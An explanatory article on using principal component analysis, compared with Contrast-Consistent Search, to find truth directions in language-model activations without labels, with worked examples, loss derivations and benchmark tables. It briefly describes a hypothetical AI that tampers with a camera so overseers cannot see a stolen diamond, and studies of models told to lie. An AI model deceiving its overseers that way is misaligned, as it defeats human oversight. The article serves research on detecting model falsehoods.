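# PCA as a baseline for finding truth directions in language models

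## How can PCA find truth in a language model without labels?

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of measurements varies most. Since 2022, researchers have applied it to the internal states of language models to look for a truth direction, a direction along which true and false statements separate. PCA doesn't need labels showing which statements are true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced this use of PCA in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* as a simple baseline for their own method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). On average, PCA came within about one percentage point of CCS.

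### Why do without human labels?

Language models first learn by imitating text that people wrote, and many then learn from human ratings of their answers. Both kinds of training can lead a model to produce falsehoods, because the model learns common misconceptions from the text and raters reward false answers when they miss the errors. Burns and colleagues attribute this to the training objective rather than a lack of ability, so they do not expect larger models alone to fix it. They instead look for latent knowledge, which is what a model represents about the world, whether or not it appears in the output.

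*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) named the problem and gave its usual illustration. An AI system guards a diamond and chooses its actions by predicting what a camera will show. Some plans keep the diamond safe, but others swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video looks just as good. The predictor gets the video right, so its internal computation must somehow reflect the tampering, but a person watching the video cannot see that it happened.

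Suppose the owners now train a "reporter" to answer questions about the diamond, using only cases where people are sure of the answer. A reporter that translates the predictor's internal state into words would answer all of these cases correctly, and so would one that works out what a person would conclude from the video. Their answers differ only where human judgement fails, which is where the owners need help. If the labels contain human mistakes, training favours the reporter that copies them.

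A method that uses no human labels is appealing because it has no human judgements to copy. Wen, Ankner and colleagues apply this idea beyond probing in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, where they fine-tune a model on labels it produced itself, selected for being logically consistent and for predicting one another. On three benchmarks, this matches fine-tuning on the datasets' own labels. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) test several methods, including PCA, and warn that errors inherited from human labels may get worse as models take on more complex work.

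### Activations, probes and principal components

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer updates a vector of numbers for every token (a word or part of a word) using the surrounding text. The vector at one layer and one token is called an activation. Researchers mostly read the activation at the last token, where the text is complete.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the text from a model's activations. A linear probe projects the activation onto a single direction and compares the resulting number with a threshold. Researchers normally train probes on labelled examples. Label-free methods look for the same kind of direction, and they can only succeed if a good one exists. Burns and colleagues point out that the model must be able to judge whether the statement is true, and must do so while processing it.

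PCA knows nothing about the property in question. Given vectors $z_1, \dots, z_n$ with an average of zero, it finds the unit vector $v$ that maximises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (v^\top z_i)^2,$$

the variance of the vectors along $v$. This $v$ is the top principal component. How much of the variance a feature accounts for is its salience, and PCA simply returns the most salient direction. In a mixed set of questions that could easily be the topic or the wording. Most of the method therefore consists of preparing the data so that truth is the largest thing left in it.

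### From questions to contrast differences

The procedure of Burns and colleagues runs as follows.

1. Write each question out twice, with opposite answers. "Are cats mammals?" becomes one text ending in "Yes" and another ending in "No". This is a contrast pair, $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$. One member is true and the other false, and nobody needs to know which. Any task with two exclusive answers will do: for the review "I loved this movie", both texts ask whether the sentiment is positive or negative, and one ends in "positive", the other in "negative".
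2. Run both texts through the model and record the activations at the last token, $\phi(x_i^+)$ and $\phi(x_i^-)$.
3. Normalise. Average the activations of all the "yes" versions and subtract that average, $\mu^+$, from each of them; do the same for the "no" versions with their own average, $\mu^-$. The results are $\tilde\phi(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+$ and $\tilde\phi(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-$.
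4. Subtract one from the other to get the contrast difference, $d_i = \tilde\phi(x_i^+) - \tilde\phi(x_i^-)$.
5. Run PCA on the contrast differences and keep the top principal component, $v$.
6. Put questions with $v^\top d_i > 0$ in one group and questions with $v^\top d_i < 0$ in the other.

Step 3 removes the effect of the answer word. One text in each pair ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and this difference is probably larger than the difference in truth, which is the one of interest. (Burns and colleagues also rescale the activations at this point, but they call that less essential.) After this step, the two texts are almost identical apart from their truth, so the main difference between their activations should be related to truth. Papers call the whole procedure CRC (TPC) or CRC-TPC, for "contrastive representation clustering" by the "top principal component".

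The intuition behind using PCA in step 5 is that if a direction splits the examples into two well-separated clusters, the examples must vary a lot along it. Burns and colleagues note that variance is an imperfect guide to a direction's importance, because a network could stretch a direction at one layer and shrink it again at the next without behaving any differently.

PCA on paired differences has a precedent in work on word embeddings, an older technique that gives each word one fixed vector. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) looked for the direction that encodes gender. A single pair of words is unreliable for this ("man" is also an exclamation and a verb), so they ran PCA on the difference vectors of ten pairs, including she–he, daughter–son and Mary–John. One component explained most of the variance. When they repeated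 the analysis on sets of ten random vectors, the variance explained fell much more gradually from one component to the next. Ten vectors is still a small sample, and a lucky choice of pairs could make the result look stronger than it is. Burns and colleagues call their own method similar in spirit, except that it needs no labels. A person can write contrast pairs without knowing any of the answers, whereas they would know which word in each gender pair is feminine.

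### A worked example

Suppose a toy model's activations have only three coordinates, for truth, answer word and topic. For four questions, $s = (1, 1, -1, -1)$ records whether "yes" is the true answer to each, and $c = (3, -3, -3, 3)$ records each question's topic. The "yes" version of question $i$ has activation $(s_i, 4, c_i)$ and the "no" version has $(-s_i, -4, c_i)$. Changing the answer flips the signs of the truth and answer-word coordinates but doesn't change the topic coordinate.

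| Question | "Yes", raw | "No", raw | "Yes", normalised | "No", normalised | Contrast difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 4, 3) | (−1, −4, 3) | (1, 0, 3) | (−1, 0, 3) | (2, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 4, −3) | (−1, −4, −3) | (1, 0, −3) | (−1, 0, −3) | (2, 0, 0) |
| 3 | (−1, 4, −3) | (1, −4, −3) | (−1, 0, −3) | (1, 0, −3) | (−2, 0, 0) |
| 4 | (−1, 4, 3) | (1, −4, 3) | (−1, 0, 3) | (1, 0, 3) | (−2, 0, 0) |

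Across the eight raw activations, the answer word has a variance of 16, topic has 9 and truth has 1. The three coordinates are uncorrelated, so the first principal component of the raw data would be the answer word, which separates texts ending in "Yes" from those ending in "No".

The "yes" versions average $(0, 4, 0)$ and the "no" versions $(0, -4, 0)$. Normalisation subtracts these averages, which removes the effect of the answer word. But topic now has nine times the variance of truth, so PCA would sort the questions by subject. Subtracting one member of each pair from the other removes topic, because both share it, and leaves $(2s, 0, 0)$. The top principal component is then the truth axis, and a threshold at zero puts questions 1 and 2 in one group and 3 and 4 in the other.

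Subtracting without normalising first would give $(2s, 8, 0)$. Standard PCA would remove the 8 anyway, because it centres its input and the 8 is the same for every question. Without centring, PCA would wrongly return the second coordinate's axis as the main direction.

Real activations do not fully meet the toy model's assumptions that the answer word shifts every question's activations by the same amount and that only truth changes sign with the answer. Any other feature that changes sign with the answer also remains after both steps, and PCA will return that feature instead if it is salient enough.

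### The CCS probe and its loss

CCS starts from the same contrast pairs and the same normalised activations, but it trains a probe on them. The probe turns each activation into a probability that the text is true:

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top \tilde\phi(x) + b),$$

where $\theta$ is the direction, $b$ an offset, and $\sigma$ the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts $\theta$ and $b$ to make the sum of two penalties, averaged over all pairs, as small as possible:

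$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[p(x_i^+) - \left(1 - p(x_i^-)\right)\right]^2, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2.$$

The consistency term expresses the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. A probe could satisfy this rule perfectly by assigning 0.5 to everything, so the confidence term pushes the smaller of the two probabilities towards zero. Its penalty is 0.25 for the pair (0.5, 0.5) but only 0.01 for (0.9, 0.1). The confidence term isn't enough on its own either, because it is zero for a probe that assigns every text a probability of 0, whereas the consistency penalty for that probe is the maximum of 1.

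In the four-question example, a CCS probe along the topic axis gives both members of a pair the same probability, so it can be consistent only by answering 0.5, which is not confident. A probe along the truth axis can satisfy both the consistency and confidence terms almost completely. The consistency term thus helps CCS avoid the topic axis, roughly as subtraction does for PCA.

CCS classifies a question by averaging $p(x_i^+)$ and $1 - p(x_i^-)$ and checking whether the result exceeds 0.5. Training starts from a random direction, so Burns and colleagues repeat it ten times and keep the run with the lowest loss, which they can identify without labels. PCA has no random starting direction and no settings to tune.

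The confidence term also makes CCS more like PCA than its stated purpose suggests. When Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed the term and blocked the 0.5 solution by other means, accuracy still fell sharply. They attribute this to the term favouring directions of high variance, because extreme probabilities require large projections. When they trained on a symmetric version of the confidence term alone, using film reviews, the directions they found had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the top principal component of the activations (1 would mean the same direction).

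### Which side is true?

PCA and CCS both sort the questions into two groups without indicating which group has "yes" as its true answer. If the activations vary most along $v$, they vary just as much along $-v$, so a PCA routine may return either. In the example, the projections are either 2, 2, −2, −2 or −2, −2, 2, 2. CCS has the same ambiguity because swapping the two probabilities in every pair doesn't change its loss.

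Burns and colleagues use the test labels to choose the sign. They score both ways of naming the groups and report the better score. Farquhar and colleagues, in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), do the same for both PCA and CCS, and call the step "truth-disambiguation". Canavan and colleagues choose the sign that gives the higher AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random true item above a random false one. Mallen and colleagues, in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), use a separate labelled validation set instead, so the test labels don't affect the choice.

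The published accuracies are therefore not wholly unsupervised, because labels settle one yes-or-no choice per test set. This choice raises the score of a useless direction only slightly. Burns and colleagues mostly test on 400 questions at a time, where coin-flipping would score about 52% on average under the better-of-two rule instead of 50%. The choice matters more for a direction that separates the groups well but points the wrong way, since a classifier that is right 30% of the time is reported as 70% accurate. The accuracies measure how well a direction separates true from false, which is easier than answering questions correctly with no help.

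Burns and colleagues also sketch a way to determine the sign without labels. Take two statements that the method has put in different groups. One must be true and the other false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement and joining them with "or" makes a true one. The group to which the method assigns the "and" sentence is therefore the false group. This works only if the model can handle such compound sentences. *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang) used this kind of logic to make CCS fully unsupervised.

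Apart from its sign, the direction does not depend on labels. Vicidomini (2026) proves this for an uncentred form of the method in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*. The top direction depends on the pair differences $d_i$ only through the sum of the products $d_i d_i^\top$. Swapping which member of a pair counts as true turns $d_i$ into $-d_i$, but the minus signs cancel in the product. Swapping the labels in any number of pairs therefore leaves the sum the same, and the direction is unchanged up to sign.

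Labels can also enter earlier, through the choice of data. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets so that each answer was correct equally often, which requires knowing the answers. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* raises the possibility that the success of CCS depends on this balance. If so, the method would not be truly unsupervised even with the sign problem solved.

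## Do the contrast pairs, rather than the CCS loss, do the work?

CCS combines contrast pairs with a loss that favours consistent and confident probabilities. In May 2023, the machine-learning researcher Scott Emmons argued that the pairs account for almost all of its accuracy, though most explanations he had heard credited the loss. PCA uses the same pairs without the loss and reaches about 97% of CCS's accuracy, and another method without the loss reaches 98%. Farquhar and colleagues report in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that their own experiments largely agree with his conclusion.

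The other method is bimodal salience search, which Burns and colleagues tested alongside PCA. It looks for a direction along which the contrast differences form two tight clusters, one on each side of zero, by minimising

$$\frac{\operatorname{var}\{v^\top d_i : v^\top d_i < 0\} + \operatorname{var}\{v^\top d_i : v^\top d_i \ge 0\}}{\operatorname{var}\{v^\top d_i\}}.$$

The method divides by the total variance, so stretching a direction doesn't change its score, which avoids PCA's dependence on scale. Emmons calls the method linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a classical technique for separating labelled groups. Burns and colleagues say their loss is similar to LDA's but needs no labels.

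CCS and PCA also classify in the same way, although they are described differently. The averaging rule in CCS is equivalent to answering "yes" when $p(x_i^+) > p(x_i^-)$. The sigmoid is increasing and both probabilities use the same offset $b$, so this condition reduces to $\theta^\top d_i > 0$. PCA applies the same rule to the same contrast differences, with $v$ in place of $\theta$, so the two methods can disagree about a question only because their directions differ.

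Emmons's comparison changes the method but keeps the pairs, so it shows that the loss is replaceable without measuring what the pairs contribute. Nobody can run CCS without pairs, because its loss compares the two members of each pair. Roger, in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023), provides some evidence about the pairs by measuring the accuracy of untrained CCS probes, which are random directions. They averaged 75% on some easy datasets. Choosing the better sign lifts any probe above 50%, but random directions could hardly average 75% unless truth already accounted for much of the variation in the contrast differences. One of the CCS authors replied that this probably doesn't hold for most models and datasets, and that going from 75% to 95% still removes four-fifths of the errors.

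### How close is the tie?

Burns and colleagues compared the methods on six models (RoBERTa, DeBERTa, GPT-J, T5, UnifiedQA and T0) and ten datasets. The datasets covered review sentiment, text topics, whether one sentence follows from another, story endings, common sense and yes-or-no questions about a passage. They took 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), used 60% for fitting and 40% for testing, and averaged results over about nine prompt wordings per dataset. They left T0 out of the overall mean because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

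The paper's main text gives averages of 69.2% for PCA and 69.8% for the bimodal search, which Emmons quotes. An appendix table for the same setting gives 70.1% and 70.2%. CCS scores 71.2% in both places, so PCA trails it by 2.0 points using the main text's figures and 1.1 using the appendix's.

| Accuracy (%) | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | T0 | Mean without T0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
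| Calibrated zero-shot | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 90.5 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 77.6 | 71.2 |
| PCA, main text | 64.6 | 76.5 | 59.9 | 66.7 | 78.3 | 58.9 | 69.2 |
| PCA, appendix | 65.7 | 77.0 | 60.8 | 68.3 | 78.8 | 65.3 | 70.1 |
| Bimodal search, main text | 62.6 | 76.8 | 60.7 | 69.7 | 79.3 | 76.7 | 69.8 |
| Bimodal search, appendix | 63.6 | 77.9 | 61.9 | 67.4 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 70.2 |
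| Supervised probe | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 90.5 | 83.7 |

PCA does reach 97% of CCS's accuracy in the main-text results, but this ratio makes the methods look closer than they are, because random guessing would reach 70%. PCA's gain over 50% accuracy is 91% of CCS's, or 95% with the appendix figures. Calibrated zero-shot is a harder baseline than chance. It takes the model's own answers and shifts the threshold until each answer comes up half the time. CCS beats it by 4.0 points and PCA by 2.0, or 2.9 with the appendix figures, so PCA achieves between half and three-quarters of CCS's improvement.

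CCS scores 12.5 points below the supervised probe, which learns from labels and serves as a ceiling, and PCA scores 14.5 or 13.6 points below it. The choice between CCS and PCA therefore matters much less than whatever keeps both below the probe.

Burns and colleagues estimate that such averages have a standard error from sampling of at most about 0.8 points. A lead of 1.1 points is therefore weak evidence that CCS is better, though testing both methods on the same questions makes the comparison somewhat more precise than using separate samples. The two PCA averages also differ by 0.9 points. Roger warns that the code originally released with the paper contains major bugs, which is another reason to give little weight to a difference of a point or two.

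The gap between PCA and CCS also varies by model. PCA beats CCS on RoBERTa under either set of figures, but it loses by 3 to 5 points on T5 and by about 12 or 19 on T0. Including T0 in the mean would widen the overall gap to 2.9 or 4.8 points. But the bimodal search, which also has no consistency loss, does about as well as CCS on T0. This suggests that T0's contrast differences do separate by truth, but often not along the direction of greatest variance. PCA's accuracy on T0 also varies greatly with prompt wording, with a standard deviation of 13 points in the main-text results.

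Another experiment put several absurd answers before each question, such as a human life expectancy of 10 years. UnifiedQA's calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The bimodal search also rose, from 80.0% to 83.4%, and PCA fell only from 78.8% to 76.7%. Resistance to misleading prompts was one of the main attractions of CCS, but methods that don't use its loss have most of the same resistance.

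Emmons suggested that the remaining gap might come from the offset $b$, which CCS learns and PCA lacks. He didn't test this, but proposed comparing the methods by AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, or giving PCA a better threshold than zero. The offset cancels when CCS compares the two members of a pair, so it can't act as a threshold there and could matter only by changing the direction that training finds. Canavan and colleagues later scored both methods by AUROC on solutions to maths problems, using Llama 3.1 8B. The two methods responded similarly to changes in the training data. Both did about as well or better when all the training solutions were wrong, and much worse when all were right.

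### Why PCA rewards consistency too

PCA was never told that a statement and its negation should get opposite scores, yet its objective favours directions where they do. For a candidate direction $v$, let $X = v^\top\tilde\phi(x^+)$ be the score of the "yes" version and $Y = v^\top\tilde\phi(x^-)$ the score of the "no" version. PCA maximises the variance of $X - Y$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(X - Y) = E[(X-Y)^2] - (E[X] - E[Y])^2 = E[X^2] + E[Y^2] - 2E[XY].$$

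The last step holds because normalisation gives $X$ and $Y$ an average of zero. Emmons credits this decomposition to Nora Belrose, who later published a matrix version with colleagues at the research group EleutherAI (2024).

The terms $E[X^2] + E[Y^2]$ are large when scores lie far from zero, much as the confidence term in CCS favours probabilities near 0 or 1. The term $-2E[XY]$ is large when the two members of a pair have opposite scores, which corresponds to the consistency term in CCS.

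In the four-question example from the previous section, the normalised scores along the truth axis are 1 and −1 or the reverse, so the confidence part is $1 + 1 = 2$, the consistency part is 2, and the variance is 4. Along the topic axis, both members of a pair score 3 or both score −3, so the confidence part is $9 + 9 = 18$, the consistency part is −18, and the variance is zero.

PCA's success shows that researchers can replace the CCS loss with a simpler objective that has similar ingredients, but it doesn't show that consistency is irrelevant. It also weakens the broader hope, encouraged by CCS, that writing more of truth's logical properties into a loss would identify truth more precisely. A specially designed loss might still help with concepts whose structure PCA doesn't reward.

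PCA also has a weakness. The formula adds the two parts, so a large enough confidence part can make up for a complete lack of consistency. Suppose the example had a fourth coordinate along which the two members of each pair had unrelated scores, each with a variance of 9. The total would be $9 + 9 - 0 = 18$, and PCA would choose this coordinate over the truth coordinate.

### Similar answers from different directions

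If PCA and CCS pick up the same feature, they should make the same mistakes as well as reach similar accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues measured how often the two gave the same answer, averaging over ten random starts of CCS, and compared this with how often two independent classifiers with the same accuracies would agree. Independent classifiers with accuracies $a$ and $b$ agree with probability $ab + (1-a)(1-b)$, so two that are right 90% and 80% of the time would agree on 74% of questions. PCA and CCS agreed more often than independent classifiers would in every case, across three datasets and three language models.

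Farquhar and colleagues take this as support for Emmons and as a sign that the consistency condition does little. But agreeing more often than independent classifiers would is weak evidence, because any two reasonable classifiers reading the same activations will tend to fail on the same hard questions. The result fits the view that PCA and CCS find the same feature, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. A more practical difference is that in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, PCA and k-means clustering performed well and varied less between random starts than CCS did.

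Roger tested the loss more directly. He trained 20 CCS probes in sequence, requiring each one's direction to be at right angles to the earlier ones. He used UnifiedQA and GPT-J, and only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy. Average accuracy declined only slightly over the 20 probes. On UnifiedQA, with all the datasets combined, it fell from 92% for the first probe to 91% for the second. A low CCS loss therefore doesn't identify a unique truth direction.

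This doesn't mean that the model stores 20 separate representations of truth. When Roger removed the single direction from the average false activation to the average true one, accuracy fell to about 50% for both CCS and supervised probes. Each of the 20 probes can partly overlap with that direction while being at right angles to the others. The CCS author who replied to Roger said that 20 probes that sort the questions into the same two groups would be equivalent for practical purposes.

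The loss was also a poor guide to accuracy. Assigning every text a probability of 0.4 gives a CCS loss of $0.4^2 + (0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.2$, and trained probes sometimes had a higher loss than this on new questions. They often rated both the "yes" and the "no" version as true, or both as false, with great confidence. Their accuracy was still high because the final answer depends only on which version gets the higher probability, and that was usually the correct one.

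### When the loss makes a difference

Schouten and Bloem tested the terms of the CCS loss separately on the middle layer of Llama-2-7B, using 30 random starts and a version of CCS without the offset $b$. On five datasets where CCS worked reliably, average accuracies ranged from 87% to 100% with the full loss, from 81% to 100% with the confidence term alone, and from 60% to 70% with the consistency term alone. The confidence term alone nearly matches the full loss. It draws probes towards the top principal components, as the previous section described, whereas probes trained only for consistency point almost entirely away from them.

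The consistency term still helps. On film reviews, adding it raised average accuracy from 81% to 87% and reduced the standard deviation across random starts from 9 points to less than 1.

The CCS loss may contribute more where truth is less salient. Schouten and Bloem compared CCS with PCA on contrast differences at two tokens, the answer and the full stop after it. The table gives the median of the 30 CCS runs, and the last column shows their proposed remedy.

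| Accuracy (%) | CCS, answer | PCA, answer | CCS, full stop | PCA, full stop | Remedy, full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 | 100 | 92 | 56 | 93 |
| Spanish–English translation | 99 | 98 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Cities and countries | 99 | 99 | 98 | 51 | 99 |
| Amazon reviews | 94 | 94 | 93 | 53 | 93 |
| IMDB film reviews | 87 | 87 | 88 | 87 | 89 |
| EntailmentBank | 86 | 82 | 93 | 86 | 89 |
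| SNLI | 86 | 77 | 85 | 81 | 87 |
| COPA | 55 | 54 | 47 | 49 | 48 |
| RTE | 50 | 49 | 57 | 58 | 58 |

At the answer token, PCA comes within a point of CCS on seven of the nine datasets, although on COPA and RTE both methods are close to chance. At the full stop, PCA fails on three datasets where CCS is more than 90% accurate. The contrast differences still contain the information needed to classify the examples, but not in their top component. The second component classifies the cities with 97% accuracy and the Amazon reviews with 92%, and the fourth classifies the comparisons with 94%. Schouten and Bloem think PCA probably picks a direction with high overall variance here, as it would in the example with unrelated scores.

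These three datasets are the clearest exception to Emmons's claim. CCS and PCA used the same pairs and activations, so the pairs cannot explain a gap of about 40 points. Emmons drew his conclusion from experiments that read the activations at the last token, which was normally the answer. PCA works only if truth is the most salient difference within the pairs, which is more often the case at that token.

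### Consistency relative to variance

Schouten and Bloem argue that a probe should look for relative contrast consistency. Opposite scores within a pair mean that $X + Y$ is close to zero. But $X + Y$ is also close to zero along any direction where the activations barely vary, which is why the consistency term fails on its own. What matters is whether $X + Y$ varies little compared with $X$ and $Y$ themselves. One way to measure this is to subtract:

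$$E[(X+Y)^2] - E[X^2] - E[Y^2] = 2E[XY].$$

The best direction makes this quantity as negative as possible. In the example, it is $-2$ for the truth axis, 18 for topic and 0 for the coordinate with unrelated scores, so this method picks truth where PCA would not. In effect, it keeps the consistency part of PCA's objective and drops the confidence part. It doesn't pick directions with almost no variance, because $E[XY]$ is close to zero there too.

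Finding this direction is an eigenproblem. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. If the rows of $X_+$ and $X_-$ hold the normalised activations of the "yes" and "no" versions, the direction needed is the eigenvector of

$$X_+^\top X_- + X_-^\top X_+$$

with the most negative eigenvalue. PCA solves an eigenproblem as well, with the covariance matrix of the contrast differences. Like PCA, the new method therefore has an exact solution and no random start. Schouten and Bloem also try dividing instead of subtracting, which gives $E[(X+Y)^2] / (E[X^2] + E[Y^2])$. This ratio is 0 for the truth axis, 1 for the unrelated scores and 2 for topic, whatever the scale of each direction.

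Both versions reach between 93% and 99% on the three datasets where PCA failed at the full stop. On datasets where CCS depended heavily on its random start, both mostly scored between its best and worst runs. The eigenvalues help to explain this dependence. For the Amazon reviews, one eigenvalue is clearly larger than the rest, which suggests that the pairs differ mainly in one feature. For SNLI, where CCS was much less reliable, the eigenvalues are more evenly spread, so the pairs probably differ in several ways.

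EleutherAI's experiments suggest the opposite. Belrose and colleagues weighted the confidence and consistency parts of PCA's objective separately, and their consistency part uses essentially the same matrix as Schouten and Bloem's remedy. They trained probes on easy questions in contexts where a model answered truthfully, then tested them on harder questions in contexts where its developers had trained it to make errors. Averaged over all layers, the best settings included the confidence part and left out consistency, with an AUROC of 0.648. Weighting the two equally, as PCA does, gave 0.611.

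The differences were small, and the probes' training activations came from a kind of text that the models hadn't seen in fine-tuning. Belrose and colleagues also subtracted the two scores in each pair when classifying, so even a probe trained without the consistency term used the contrast between "yes" and "no". The two studies also measured different things. Schouten and Bloem tested probes on the kind of data they were fitted to, and found that a stronger preference for consistency helped. EleutherAI tested whether probes carried over to harder questions and untruthful contexts, and found that it slightly hurt.

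## What do PCA plots of true and false statements show?

Researchers also use PCA to visualise activations without classifying them. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) plots statements along the top two principal components of a model's activations, and in many of the plots the true and false statements form separate clusters. Each point is a single statement, unlike in PCA on contrast differences. Marks and Tegmark subtract only the dataset's average activation, which does not remove differences in topic or wording. They use labels to colour the points, but not to find the components.

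### Choosing the statements, the token and the layer

Marks and Tegmark wanted to know whether models represent truth in the same way across different subjects and sentence forms. They wrote simple statements that the models would very likely understand, using one fixed template for each dataset.

| Curated dataset | Template or example |
|---|---|
| Cities | "The city of [city] is in [country]." |
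| Spanish translations | "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'." |
| Larger than, smaller than (two datasets) | "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four." |
| Negated cities, negated translations (two datasets) | The same templates with "not" |
| Conjunctions, disjunctions (two datasets) | Two city statements joined with "and" or "or" |

They tried to keep the wording from revealing which statements were true. For example, they drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true statements, so that sentences ending in "China" would not be true more often than others. They also used three less tidy datasets from earlier work, which contain claims about companies, general claims written by GPT-3, and statements that test factual recall. Some of these are ambiguous, such as "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable."

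Marks and Tegmark studied Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. To decide which activations to plot, they used patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. One prompt contains two labelled statements, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada" for the model to label. A second prompt replaces Chicago with Toronto, which makes the statement true. They copied the activation at one token and one layer from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, measured how far the output moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", and repeated this for every token and layer.

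Activations over the city name had a large effect, probably because they encode the city. So did activations at the end of the prompt, which encode the answer the model is about to give. A third group lay between them, over the last word of the statement and its full stop. Its position suggests that it summarises the whole statement, so Marks and Tegmark looked there for a representation of truth. In Llama-2-13B, they plotted the activation at the full stop in layer 15. They left out the labelled examples this time, so nothing in the text prompted the model to consider whether the statement was true.

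### Separate clusters, but not always along the same direction

In the 13B and 70B models, true and false statements separate in the top two principal components of the curated datasets. In the 13B model, this separation appears rapidly in the early-middle layers, and somewhat later for more complicated statements such as conjunctions.

The plots also show that the top component of the city statements in Llama-2-13B separates true from false statements in other datasets, including some of the untidy ones. Of the results in the plots, this is the closest to using PCA as a truth detector, because a direction found without labels on one topic also separates statements on others.

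PCA plots of statements comparing two numbers vary with model size. In the 7B model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements cluster by surface features, such as whether they contain the word "eighty". In the 13B model, both sets of statements separate by truth but in opposite directions, so the true "larger than" statements lie on the same side as the false "smaller than" ones. In the 70B model, both sets separate by truth in the same direction.

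A similar change occurs across the layers of a single model, Llama-2-13B. In early layers, the direction from false to true statements about cities is opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions are roughly at right angles by layer 12 and line up in later layers.

### An explanation with two features

Marks and Tegmark suggest that these patterns come from two features, one that correlates with truth in both datasets and one that correlates with truth in one dataset and falsehood in the other. For the cities, the second feature might be how closely the two place names are associated. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated both in "The city of Paris is in France", which is true, and in "The city of Paris is not in France", which is false.

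A small calculation shows how this could produce all three patterns. Suppose a model represents truth along a unit vector $u$, with true statements at $a$ and false ones at $-a$. It represents close association along another unit vector $w$, at right angles to $u$, with values $b$ and $-b$. The difference between the average true statement and the average false one is then

$$2(au + bw) \text{ for affirmative statements}, \qquad 2(au - bw) \text{ for negated ones.}$$

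The cosine of the angle between these two directions is

$$\frac{a^2 - b^2}{a^2 + b^2}.$$

The cosine between the directions is close to 1 (aligned) if truth is much more salient than association, 0 (at right angles) if the two are equally salient, and close to −1 (opposite) if association is much more salient. On this account, the directions rotate across layers because truth gradually becomes more salient than association.

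If this account is right, a probe should also improve when its training data include both statements and their negations, because averaging the two differences cancels $w$ and leaves $2au$. The plots alone don't show what the second feature is, and "close association" is only a plausible guess.

### How much can a plot prove?

A PCA plot shows how large the effect of truth is compared with everything else that varies in the dataset. Let $\theta = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$ be the difference between the average true and average false activation. If half of the statements are true, the covariance matrix that PCA analyses is

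$$\Sigma_{\text{within}} + \tfrac{1}{4}\theta\theta^\top,$$

where $\Sigma_{\text{within}}$ describes the variation among statements with the same truth value. The top component lies close to $\theta$ only if the second term outweighs the first.

Marks and Tegmark designed their datasets to limit variation unrelated to truth. They restricted the number statements to numbers between 51 and 99, because with smaller numbers the top components reflected the size of the numbers instead. The choice of token matters for the same reason. When they used activations from the last word of each statement rather than the full stop, the top components sometimes reflected the word itself, and sentences ending in "China" formed one cluster whether they were true or not. A plot that clearly separates true from false statements is therefore evidence that the model has a direction related to truth, but not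 that truth would be prominent in ordinary text.

A plot without clusters is even weaker evidence that no truth direction exists. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025), Long, Fu and colleagues made PCA plots for Llama 3.1 8B. True and false statements about cities separated almost completely by layer 14, but true and false statements in the general-claim and factual-recall sets overlapped at every layer. The model still labelled about three-quarters of these harder statements correctly, and probes trained on simple statements partly separated the true ones from the false. Long and colleagues attribute the overlap to differences in vocabulary and syntax, which dominate the top components when sentences vary more. A lower component can still separate true from false, as one did for some contrast differences at the full stop.

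Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured how much of the variance lies along a truth direction. In layer 25 of the same model, the direction of a supervised truth probe accounted for 17% of the variance among city statements, but only 1% among one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52". The probe separated correct sums from incorrect ones well, but a direction at right angles to it accounted for 33% of the variance, and PCA would return something close to that direction. Even among the city statements, one direction at right angles to the probe accounted for 29% of the variance, more than the probe's own direction.

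Some recent work uses PCA only for illustration. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) compared a model told to answer honestly with the same model told to lie. Their PCA plots show that the truth directions in the two conditions start out parallel and become nearly opposite in later layers. They measured the angles and the separation using the full activations, so that these results would not depend on PCA.

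### Is it truth or plausible text?

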